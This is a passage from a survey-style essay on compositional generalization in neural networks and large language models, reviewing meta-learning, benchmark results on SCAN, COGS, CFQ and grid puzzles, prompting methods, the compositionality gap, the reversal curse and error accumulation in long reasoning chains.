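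If this view is correct, systematicity develops through learning, as Chalmers had suggested, and need not be built into the architecture. The earlier children show compositional skill, however, the less time they have had to learn it. Mondorf and colleagues, whose work on spatial puzzles is discussed next, cite a 2025 paper by Dautriche and Chemla that reports evidence of this skill in one-year-olds. A defender of the view could answer that some of the training happened during evolution.

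The larger difficulty is transfer. Lake and Baroni's network had practised only on languages of coloured circles, which their participants had never practised at all. If people acquired their skill by meta-learning, they acquired it from speech and schooling, and could then apply it to an unfamiliar task in about 20 minutes. An MLC network cannot read a word that was not in its training vocabulary. So if meta-learning explains human systematicity, it must involve much broader practice than MLC provides. Large language models get something closer to this, and Goodale and Mascarenhas take GPT-4's score of 58% on the same task as a bad sign for the proposal.

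### The same method on spatial puzzles

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether MLC works outside made-up languages. Its tasks were inspired by ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In one episode, objects of a certain shape rotate clockwise, objects of a certain colour move one cell to the right, and objects next to a certain other object grow to the left. Six study examples show one of these changes at a time, and six show two together. The query contains an object with all three features, so all three changes apply.

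The researchers left some sets of three changes out of the training queries and used them as test queries. A transformer with 5.7 million weights, trained by MLC, solved 78.26% of the test queries, and the average over four divisions of the data was 86.73%. When the researchers removed the study examples that showed two changes together, the average fell to 21.01%. The network was apparently much better at extending pairs of changes to sets of three than at combining single changes.

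General-purpose language models did very badly, as the table shows. The first column gives the percentage of problems they solved when the examples already showed all three changes together, so there was nothing to recombine.

| Model | Examples show all three changes | Examples show one or two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.28 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.08 | 2.66 |
| o3-mini, low setting | 64.04 | 0.53 |
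| MLC | 99.92 | 78.26 |

These figures are weak evidence of how well language models combine ideas in general. Newer models have since replaced all three, and two of them failed most of the puzzles even when there was nothing to combine. The MLC network had also trained on over 80,000 episodes of this type. A fairer comparison is with the system that won the 2024 ARC Prize, a language model with eight billion weights specially trained on such puzzles. It scored 0.70% before and 78.20% after further training on the study examples from the test episodes.

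The spatial results show that MLC is not limited to strings of words. They don't answer the critics' main complaint, though, because the individual changes were all familiar from training. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how MLC would handle more complex changes.

### Inside meta-trained networks

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, studied how a meta-trained network arrives at its answers. They trained a small transformer on episodes like those of MLC. It scored 98% on new episodes, and they traced the attention heads responsible.

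Suppose the study examples are A = red, B = blue, D = pink and "A S D = pink red", where S swaps its two arguments. The question is "B S A". The network's method is roughly as follows:

1. It finds A and B in the study examples and marks them with their positions in the question, so A is third and B is first. The colours red and blue inherit these marks.
2. In "A S D = pink red", it marks each colour with the position of its word on the left. Pink gets "third", because D is the third symbol, and red gets "first".
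3. To write its first answer, it reads the first mark in "pink red", which is "third", and looks for the colour marked "third" in step 1. This is red.
4. The next mark is "first", so it writes blue.

The positions work like variables, so the same steps give an answer for any colours. When Tang and colleagues disabled the heads that carry the marks, the information about position disappeared from later steps, and editing the network's internal activity changed its answers in predictable ways. The network had therefore learned an operation that responds to structure, though nobody had built one in. Fodor and Pylyshyn took such operations to be characteristic of a classical mind. These results don't show whether MLC's larger network works this way. If it does, it could fail on positions it never had to mark during training, which might explain some of its failures with long responses.

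A 2026 result concerns a different kind of meta-learning, called MAML. An MLC network keeps its weights fixed when given a new task, but MAML updates them in a few training steps. Meta-training is used to find starting weights from which these steps work well. Goodale and Mascarenhas regard this as meta-learning in the usual sense and describe MLC as closer to pretraining.

In *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026) used MAML to meta-train networks on simple tasks, such as writing sequences that alternate between two numbers, like "5 42 5 42". Each number can be anything from 0 to 99, which gives 10,000 tasks. They scored each network from 0 to 1 by how well its sequences matched the intended ones. Meta-trained transformers averaged 1.00 after one training step, while transformers with random starting weights averaged 0.062 after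 five.

Tenenbaum and McCoy then treated all the weights of an adapted network as one long vector. They added the vectors for the tasks [1, 5] and [2, 6] and subtracted the vector for [2, 5]. The resulting network wrote sequences alternating 1 and 6, although nobody had trained it to. This makes sense if adapting the network adds one change to the weights for the first number and another for the second, because the subtraction cancels the changes for 2 and 5 and leaves those for 1 and 6. The pattern held for several network designs and types of task, and it was much more reliable in meta-trained networks than in networks with random or ordinarily pretrained starting weights.

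This kind of structure makes some gaps unlikely, because the weights for three tasks largely determine the weights for a fourth. But the tasks are far simpler than MLC's grammars, and the fourth task always comes from the family covered by meta-training. The test also can't be applied directly to MLC, because each network uses the same weights for every grammar. The nearest equivalent would be to add and subtract the internal vectors that a network forms as it reads study examples from different grammars.

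## How do large language models do on the tests earlier networks failed?

Large language models train on much broader data than an MLC network does, covering nearly every kind of text people write. Most of the networks that failed SCAN, COGS and CFQ started from random weights and learned only from each benchmark's own examples. In 2020, researchers began testing pretrained models on the same benchmarks. At first they fine-tuned the models, which means continuing their training on examples of a new task. Later they left the weights unchanged and put worked examples in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers.

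### Fine-tuned models

In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020), Furrer, van Zee and colleagues fine-tuned T5, the pretrained transformer that Yao and Koller later tried on COGS. T5 comes in versions from 60 million to 11 billion weights. To see what pretraining contributed, they also trained the smallest version from random weights. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the CFQ scores averaged over the splits with the highest compound divergence.

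| Version of T5 | "Jump" | "Around right" | Length | CFQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights, not pretrained | 1.4 | 5.3 | 19.4 | 21.4 |
| 60 million weights, pretrained | 84.1 | 31.8 | 10.9 | 28.0 |
| 11 billion weights, pretrained | 98.3 | 49.2 | 2.0 | 40.9 |

Pretraining nearly solved the "jump" test. Furrer and colleagues suspect that it places the vectors of similar words close together, so a model pretrained on English text already treats "jump" like "walk". This supports the view that earlier networks failed because SCAN's training data didn't indicate what kind of word "jump" is.

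Pretraining helped less when the test required a new combination of familiar phrases. The largest T5 scored only 49.2% on the "around right" test, which Chaabouni and colleagues' small transformer nearly solved without pretraining. Pretraining lowered scores on long commands, and on CFQ it helped only with questions whose lengths had occurred in training.

It did transfer better than specialized designs. CGPS, which had nearly solved the "jump" test, scored only 7.1% on CFQ, about half the score of an ordinary LSTM.

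### Least-to-most prompting

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, solved the length split without further training. They used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family specialized for code. Their method has the model split a problem into easier ones and solve them in order, with the earlier answers included in the prompt.

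For the command "look around right thrice and walk twice", the model first receives eight examples of how to split commands. It returns the shorter commands "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then receives 14 worked translations, followed by the commands one at a time:

1. "Look right" gives RTURN LOOK.
2. "Look around right" repeats that four times, which makes 8 actions.
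3. "Look around right thrice" repeats the result three times, which makes 24 actions.
4. "Walk twice" gives WALK WALK.
5. The full command joins the last two results, which makes 26 actions.

The program adds each answer to the prompt before the next step. The final answer is longer than any response in the length split's training set, but each step is short. The model also writes in a shorthand borrowed from Python, such as "LOOK" * 2, which a script expands.

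With least-to-most prompting, one OpenAI model scored 99.7% on the length split. The same model scored 16.7% when the prompt contained only commands and their answers, and 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Two other OpenAI models scored 76.0% and 60.7% with least-to-most prompting and at most 6.0% without it.

The chain-of-thought prompt contained the same 14 translations and used the same shorthand, so the difference came from splitting the commands, which Zhou and colleagues had shown the model how to do. They also chose the translations to cover the meaning of every kind of SCAN command. Their result therefore shows that a language model can apply rules from a short explanation to longer cases, much as a person can after hearing what "to dax" means. It does not show that the model would find those rules in thousands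 of unexplained examples, as Lake and Baroni's networks had to.

Of the 3,920 test commands, the model got 13 wrong. In six of these it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" after "around", for example by repeating a step nine times instead of twelve. In the other seven it treated "after" as "and".

Accuracy still fell with length in a simpler task, joining the last letters of a list of words. With example lists of two and three words in the prompt, least-to-most prompting scored 94.0% on lists of four words and 74.0% on lists of 12, while chain of thought fell from 84.2% to 31.8%. Most of the mistakes with least-to-most prompting were dropped or repeated letters.

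### From commands to questions

English sentences are harder to split than SCAN commands. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to CFQ and COGS. One obstacle is that the same phrase in CFQ can need different translations in different questions. In a question about whether someone starred "a art director and editor of M0" (CFQ's generated English is not always correct), "a art director" becomes a clause saying that somebody art-directed M0. In "What was produced by a art director that M1 and M2 employed", it becomes a clause saying that somebody is an art director.

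The model therefore can't translate phrases separately and join the results. Instead, it follows a series of prompts to identify the question's clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases. A program uses this analysis to pick 4 to 35 relevant examples from a pool of 1,000. The model then translates a series of increasingly complex but complete questions, ending with the original.

This method scored 95.0% on the high-divergence splits of CFQ, where the best specialized network, trained on the full training set, had scored 90.9%. On COGS it scored 99.2%. Even if all its mistakes had been on the three kinds of structural test, it would have got about 94% of those right, whereas Kim and Linzen's networks got almost none.

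Breaking questions into parts explains less of the success on CFQ than on SCAN. On a sample of 500 CFQ questions, the same model scored 80.8% with plain examples, 87.2% with chain of thought and 94.4% with least-to-most prompting. The sample came from the split on which fine-tuned T5 models had done best, and the first two methods benefited from a vote among 16 answers. But the networks of 2019 had averaged below 19% on such splits, so most of the improvement came from pretraining and well-chosen examples.

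Drozdov and colleagues also simplified the notation for the model, replacing the database's codes with readable names in CFQ and using formulas without numbered variables in COGS. The new names made little difference, judging by a fine-tuned T5 that scored within two points of its earlier results on the renamed data. For nested clauses in COGS, they wrote a prompt that removes the outermost "that" clause and reapplied it until none were left, so the researchers supplied the procedure for handling any depth of nesting.

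### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Recent results on these benchmarks come mostly from small models. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned two openly available models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B (about eight billion weights) and Qwen-2.5-7B (about seven billion). They then trained them further with reinforcement learning, using eight attempts at each training question. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

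| Test | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, with reinforcement learning | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9 | 23.4 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 78.8 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 82.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| CFQ, high divergence | 81.1 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 80.8 |

On CFQ, both models did about twice as well as the largest T5 had in 2020. On long SCAN commands, they did little better than Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks, four years after prompting had apparently solved that test. On COGS, they scored below 86%, which a network can reach while failing every structural case.

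Reinforcement learning helped somewhat, but when the models had several attempts at each question, fine-tuning alone did about as well. The fine-tuned model could often produce the right answer, and reinforcement learning mainly moved that answer to the top of the model's candidates. Fu and Liu found that fine-tuned models tend to reproduce patterns that were common in the training set.

The strongest current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, appear to have no published scores on SCAN, COGS, SLOG, CFQ or Lake and Baroni's task with invented words and coloured circles. An isolated figure may exist. On Lake and Baroni's task, the best-known score for a language model is still GPT-4's 58%, from 2023, which is well below people's score.

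*COGITAO* (2025) provides the closest evidence about frontier models. It uses grid puzzles that require a model to combine operations, such as moving an object up and rotating it. Some prompts named the operations, and others used codes like "t1" whose meaning the model had to work out from context. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro did reasonably well on familiar combinations and when the grid size or number of objects changed, but their scores fell sharply on new combinations. Because the models could handle familiar combinations, this drop is better evidence about recombination than the low scores in Compositional-ARC. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

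### What has the model already seen?

A perfect score on SCAN from a current model would be hard to interpret. The dataset, its grammar and several published solutions have been on the web for years, so the model may have trained on them.

Leakage can also happen when the benchmark is not in the training data. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, point out that a pretrained model may have already seen the combinations that a split holds out. "Jump twice", for example, is ordinary English. The split controls only the last, small part of a pretrained model's training, whereas the experimenter chooses everything that a network starting from random weights sees.

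Drozdov and colleagues considered whether their model had seen the test data. They argued that it had probably not memorized the answers, because it did worse with plain examples than with least-to-most prompting, which also made it translate intermediate questions that it could not have seen in training. This is good evidence against simple recall, but pretraining may still have taught the model something about the benchmark's rules or notation, which would help it with new questions too.

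Leakage is much more likely to raise scores than to lower them, so low scores remain informative. The pretraining data for Fu and Liu's models could easily have included text about SCAN, but the models still failed on long commands.

A 2021 translation experiment suggests that large amounts of training data can hide a weakness. Chaabouni and colleagues limited how far their transformer's attention could reach and added learned gates, which raised its "jump" score from 3.4% to 43.0%. One of the modified designs did no better than the original at translating German into English, for which there is plenty of training data. But it scored up to 13.1% higher on a standard measure of translation quality for Nepali and Sinhala, which have little training data.

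It also did 14% better on a French version of the "jump" test. French puts "specific" after the noun and "new" before it. In training, the word for "response" occurred only with "specific", but the test sentences contained "new response". Recombining seems to matter most when the training data are sparse, which will rarely be true of common English words for a model trained on much of the web.

One remedy is to write new material. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) describes datasets designed to separate what they teach from what models already know from pretraining. When the researchers gave models parts of this material in the prompt or through fine-tuning, the models sometimes generalized better from the prompt. Fine-tuning improved when the researchers added to the training data inferences that a model had made from material in its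 prompt. The advantage of prompting may help explain why fine-tuned models still fail on long SCAN commands that a model prompted by Zhou and colleagues handled in 2022, although their prompt also explained the rules.

Invented words give similar control, because a model can't know in advance that "dax" means yellow. Lake and Baroni's grammar is now public too, but a program can generate others, as one does during MLC's training. Griffiths and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, which differ enough from a model's training data and put people and machines on a roughly equal footing. They think the gap in compositional ability between networks and people is smaller than ever but remains.

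### Asking a model to write down the rules

Xu and colleagues propose showing a model every example in a small dataset, asking it to write a program that describes how the examples arise, and judging the program. This test doesn't split the data into training and test examples.

In their dataset, each input is a string of four letters and each output is a four-by-four grid of dots and stars. The first letter is A or B, the second C or D, the third E or F, and the fourth G or H, so there are 16 strings. Each position in the string controls four cells, and changing the letter there changes all four. The examples are enough to work out which cells each position controls. For example, ACEG and BCEG differ only in the first letter, so the first position controls the four cells that differ between their grids.

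The score measures how much the program compresses the examples. It is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Nobody can compute this length in general, but the length of any correct program is an upper limit on it. To make programs comparable, Xu and colleagues convert each one into a table and count every letter and every cell that its entries refer to.

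An ideal program has eight entries, each linking one letter to four cells, so its size is 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A program that just lists the examples has 16 entries, each linking four letters to 16 cells, so its size is 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Each grid that the program gets wrong adds 20, the cost of listing that example separately. The score is

100 × (320 − size) / (320 − 40)

which gives the ideal program 100 and the list 0. A program that treated the first two letters as a unit would need four entries linking two letters to eight cells, plus four ordinary entries for the other letters. Its size would be 40 + 20 = 60 and its score 93.

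Xu and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 on four layouts, with 30 datasets for each. Depending on the layout, a letter controlled a row, a two-by-two block, a column or four random cells. The table shows the average scores of five of the models.

| Model | Rows | Blocks | Columns | Random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
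| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models failed in different ways. With random cells, o3-mini wrote programs that made almost no mistakes but averaged 318 in size, so it had essentially written out the lookup table. For rows, GPT-4o wrote programs that averaged 47 in size, close to the ideal, but got nearly all 16 grids wrong.

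A learner that compared strings differing in one letter would do equally well on every layout, but the models did best when a letter's cells were next to each other in the prompt text, as they are in a row. Their scores also fell when each letter still controlled a row but the rows were in a different order from the letters. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 89.8 to 26.5, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped only to 79.0.

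The method avoids the problem of held-out combinations because it has none. But writing rules down is a different skill from following them. Xu and colleagues also gave some models eight of the 16 examples and asked them to produce the grids for strings they had not seen. For blocks, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning got 86.7% of these grids right, although its programs scored only 1.9. For random cells, it got 30% right, and its programs scored 0. The model wrote correct programs every time when Xu and colleagues gave it the rules in plain language, so poor programming doesn't explain the difference.

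Similarly, people follow grammar without being able to state most of its rules. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model can't recombine parts. A model may also list the examples because that is the safest way to reproduce them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing connects the rules a model writes with the process by which it answers, and that they convert programs into tables using hand-made procedures that may not extend to harder tasks.

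### What models answer and what they encode

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared models' answers with their internal vectors for adjective-noun phrases. They used 12 openly available models with 2 to 14 billion weights, taking a basic version, a version trained further to follow instructions, and a larger version from each of four families.

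In one test, the model has to judge whether a sentence with an adjective implies the same sentence without it. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "The alleged thief was arrested" does not imply that a thief was arrested. In another, the model has to judge whether an adjective still applies when the noun is replaced with a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. The last test has 45 sets of words such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat", and the model has to recognize that "trenchcoat" is closer in meaning to "coat" than "turncoat" is.

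On the test with the runner and the thief, the base Llama 2 model scored 78.0 out of 100 and the instruction-trained version scored 18.0. On the test with "coat", scores ranged from 45% to 96%, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones. Dhar and colleagues conclude that neither size nor instruction training reliably improves compositional performance.

Some of these scores probably come from models giving the same answer to every question. Three models scored exactly 78.49 on the test with the runner, and five scored exactly 33.33 on the one with the elephant. A model that always gave the same answer would score 33.33 if that answer was right half the time and about 78.5 if it was right 85% of the time. Instruction training may therefore have changed a model's default answer without changing how well it combines adjectives and nouns.

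To examine the models' internal vectors, Dhar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on every fifth layer of each model to predict the right answer to the first two tests. For the words related to "coat", they checked whether the vector for "coat" was closer to the vector for "trenchcoat" than to the vector for "turncoat". The results were consistently above chance and similar across versions of a model. On the first two tests, they were usually strongest in the middle layers. Yao and Koller had found a comparable mismatch in BART.

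As Dhar and colleagues acknowledge, the classifier shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. McCoy and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS used the information it encoded by editing its vectors. Nobody has made such edits to the adjective-noun phrases in these 12 models, so when the models answer wrongly, they may encode the information without using it, or the classifier may have learned the task from its own training examples.

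## Do large language models combine the facts and skills they already have?

When a question joins two facts, an experimenter can first ask for each fact separately. Compared with Dhar and colleagues' adjective tests, this makes it easier to tell whether a model lacks information or fails to use it.

### The compositionality gap

The question "When was the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* born?" takes two facts to answer, that John Boyne wrote the book and that he was born in 1971. Researchers call this a two-hop question. In 2022 Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap, the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those where it answers both sub-questions correctly.

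Suppose an experimenter asks a model about 200 books. The model answers both sub-questions correctly for 100 of them, and also gets the two-hop question right for 60 of those. The gap is 40%, the share of those 100 books for which it gets the two-hop question wrong. The other 100 books don't count, because the model may not know one of the facts.

Press and colleagues found a gap in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) repeated the test with newer models and 18 kinds of task, some of which require no recall, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The table shows the gap, in per cent, across four of these tasks, with 100 examples of each.

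| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion weights | 72 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion weights | 39 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights | 74 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion weights | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 49 |
| o4-mini, which reasons in writing first | 18 |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but further increases in size helped less, and the instruction-trained Llama 3 with 405 billion weights did no better than the version with 70 billion. Written reasoning helped OpenAI's models more than DeepSeek's, though Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly why o4-mini did better. None of these models is current, but the figures for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are more relevant because the strongest models now reason in writing.

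Some of the gap may come from the form of the questions. The prompt usually contained ten pairs, such as book titles followed by years, without stating how they were related, so the model had to work out the relation before applying it. Some pairs are ambiguous. "Taq-i Kisra" followed by "Baghdad" is meant to show the capital of the country where a landmark stands, but Baghdad is also the nearest large city. A model could therefore fail because it misread the question. This can't be the whole explanation, because Press and colleagues asked their questions in full sentences and still found a gap. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), which uses two-hop questions in several languages, also reports that models failed up to 18% of the time when they had answered both sub-questions correctly.

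### Looking for the intermediate answer

A model that answers without writing out intermediate steps has to make both hops in a single pass through its layers. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer during that pass, mainly in a Llama 3 model with three billion weights. They mainly used the logit lens, which takes a vector from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's vector into a word. This shows which words the network is closest to producing at that point.

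In one task, the model had to give the Spanish opposite of an English word, such as "auténtico" for "bogus". The English opposite, "authentic", appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. In another task, the model had to give the birth year of a film's director. When it succeeded, it went from a film such as *Cape Fear* to a year such as 1942 with no detectable sign of the director, Martin Scorsese.

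The model seems to have two ways of answering. In 82% of the examples, the sign of an intermediate answer was either strong or almost absent. Its strength was related much more to the geometry of the vectors than to the model's accuracy on a task. In some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the input's vector gives a vector close to the answer's, just as adding "woman minus man" to "king" gives a vector close to "queen". The better this worked for a task, the weaker the sign of an intermediate answer, and this relationship accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks.

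The logit lens can miss an intermediate answer, because it detects only what the network encodes in the same form as its output. But a second way of reading the vectors gave similar results, and so did experiments that altered the vectors.

The direct route resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book, in which each sentence has its own entry. The second route resembles applying one rule to the output of another. A classical theory would predict the second route for all tasks of the same form, but the network used whichever route its training had made easy. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the second route to generalize better to new combinations, but they did not test this.

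### Why writing out the steps helps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers and runs through all of them for each word it produces. If looking up one fact takes ten layers, a 40-layer network can chain at most four lookups before it has to answer. Further training can make each lookup more reliable or teach the network shortcuts such as the direct route, but it cannot add layers.

The order of the layers matters too. If a network retrieves facts about authors around layer 15, it cannot look up John Boyne's birth year when his name emerges only at layer 25. Biran and colleagues found evidence of this problem in 2024. The two hops took place at different layers and word positions, and they could correct some failures by copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one.

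Chain of thought gives a network the same second chance through text. Once the model has written "John Boyne", the name enters the first layer again, leaving a one-hop question the model can already answer. A model that writes 50 words before its answer has made 50 more passes through its layers. Each pass only has to make a small, familiar step, so one long, unfamiliar problem becomes a series of short ones. Least-to-most prompting broke down SCAN's long commands this way using steps that researchers had laid out, while a reasoning model has to choose the steps itself.

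### Facts stored in one direction

Writing out the steps helps only if the model can retrieve the fact needed at each step. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A", so retrieval can depend on the order in which the model learned the two parts of a fact.

They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. For some facts the name always came first, and for others the description always came first. The table shows what percentage of the largest GPT-3 model's answers were exactly right.

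| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

When tested in the same order as in training, the model scored lower on facts with the name first, partly because descriptions are harder to match exactly. In the reverse order, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues found that adding other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that facts are reversible, did not help, and neither did enlarging the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples.

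They also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name a parent 79% of the time, for example that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they reversed the questions it had answered correctly, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 may also have learned in training to avoid revealing information about individuals, but Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

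The reversal curse looks like the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn said minds do not have, such as understanding "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". In one way it is worse, because "A is B" and "B is A" state the same fact. But the models could understand the reversed sentence, since they easily answered the reversed question when the original sentence was in the prompt. They had trouble retrieving a fact stored in their weights during training, whereas systematicity concerns which thoughts a mind can have. Order also affects people's recall, and most find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards. Berglund and colleagues left open whether people have a form of the reversal curse.

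A plausible explanation is that the models are trained to predict the next word. Training on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" makes the title more likely after the name, but does not make the name more likely after the title. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation by comparing Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks. On one reversed task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%.

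Changing the training text can also help. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computing. Golovneva and colleagues argue that more ordinary text would not solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many would still appear in only one direction. The curse therefore seems to come from how these models learned facts, not from an inability to represent them. All of these measurements are from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how often the newest models still make the mistake.

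### Multiplication as a graph

Two-hop questions are the shortest possible chains. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied longer ones, using multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and the problem of finding the largest sum of numbers from a list without choosing two neighbours. They described each problem as a computation graph, in which each node is a value and each arrow links a value to one calculated from it.

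For 7 × 49, the graph can be built up as follows:

1. The starting nodes are the digits 7, 4 and 9.
2. The products are 7 × 9 = 63 and 7 × 4 = 28.
3. The 63 splits into a final digit, 3, and a carry, 6.
4. Adding the carry gives 28 + 6 = 34.
5. The 34 splits into the digits 4 and 3.
6. Joining the digits gives 343.

Dziri and colleagues define a graph's reasoning depth as the length of its longest chain of arrows, which is 5 here. They divide the number of nodes by the depth to get the average parallelism, a rough measure of how much has to be done at the same time. This graph has 11 nodes, so its average parallelism is 2.2. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine products instead of two, so its graph is much larger, though each step is still simple.

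ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%. As the graphs grew, accuracy fell towards zero on all three tasks. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but did badly on larger ones. Training it on worked solutions, with every step written out, gave the same result. They also spent $50,000 training it on question-answer pairs long after the scores had stopped improving, which did not help either.

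They concluded that the models had matched pieces of each problem to pieces of their training examples instead of learning a general procedure. The models' partly correct answers fit this interpretation, because the models had learned patterns that give only part of an answer. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can learn that 7 × 49 ends in 3 without learning to multiply.

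Dziri and colleagues also suggested that writing out solutions step by step could not solve the problem, because these models produce one word after another without a view of the whole. That now looks too strong. Experiments by He and colleagues compared two ways of training a small model on sequences of operations on data structures. Fine-tuning on worked solutions gave good results at the lengths used in training but much worse results on longer problems, as in *Faith and Fate*. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers, held up better on the longer problems. Both methods trained models that produce one word at a time, so at least part of the 2023 failure came from the training method.

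The multiplication scores are weak evidence about current systems, which reason at length and can often run a program to do arithmetic. But models' ability to combine what they know is still in question. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) write that language models can now solve superhuman tasks, citing OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, but are still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. As evidence of this unreliability, they cite *Faith and Fate*, Khandelwal and Pavlick's work, and LongCoT, a 2026 benchmark of long chains of reasoning by Motwani and colleagues.

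### How small errors multiply

Error accumulation, which He and colleagues gave as one reason for their results, depends heavily on how reliable each step is. The table shows the chance of completing a task if every step has the same success rate, errors are independent and no later step repairs an earlier mistake.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
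| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a model complete a task about ten times as long with the same overall reliability. Checking its work can have the same effect. If a model makes mistakes in 1% of its steps but corrects nine out of ten of those mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. A decline in accuracy with length therefore isn't by itself evidence of a failure to compose.

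The calculation assumes that the steps in a long task are as familiar as steps practised on their own. He and colleagues derived a limit without this assumption. The chance of failing the whole task is at most C × e, where e is the error rate in single-step practice and C measures how much more often some situation arises in the long task than in practice. If practice matches the long task perfectly, C equals the number of steps. With 30 steps and an error rate of 1%, the chance of failure is then at most 30%.

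If one situation arises once in every long task but makes up only one in 1,000 practice steps, C is at least 1,000. A model that always fails in this situation but handles every other one perfectly has an error rate of 0.1% on the practice steps and fails every long task. High scores on separate skills therefore guarantee little unless practice covers the situations that arise when the skills are combined.

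### Training models on combinations

He and colleagues found that practising sequences worked better than practising single operations, and their small pilot study on the use of software tools showed the same advantage. A model with four billion weights that practised requests needing one tool call did not learn to handle requests needing several, but a model that practised the longer requests could handle both. Practising sequences helped only modestly when a new task also required a skill missing from training, such as handling multidimensional data.

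Kong and colleagues measured the difference with functions that transform strings of letters. They fine-tuned a model on problems that chain three functions, then tested it on new chains of four, where it scored 4.8%. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised the score to 14.8%, while the same amount on chains of three raised it to 42.6%, so the model still failed more than half of the problems.

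Another of their experiments compares familiar and new combinations of the same length. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a model solved 98% of the three-function chains it had seen in training and 55% of new ones. When the researchers left four of the functions out of fine-tuning but kept them in reinforcement learning, the score on new chains fell to 36%, while the score on familiar ones hardly changed. Reinforcement learning worked best when its combinations did not overlap with those used for fine-tuning.

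These results agree with the earlier finding that the variety of combinations in training matters a great deal. However, they come from small models and artificial tasks. A model trained on much of the web has far more combinations in its training data than any of these models did.

### Several tasks in one prompt

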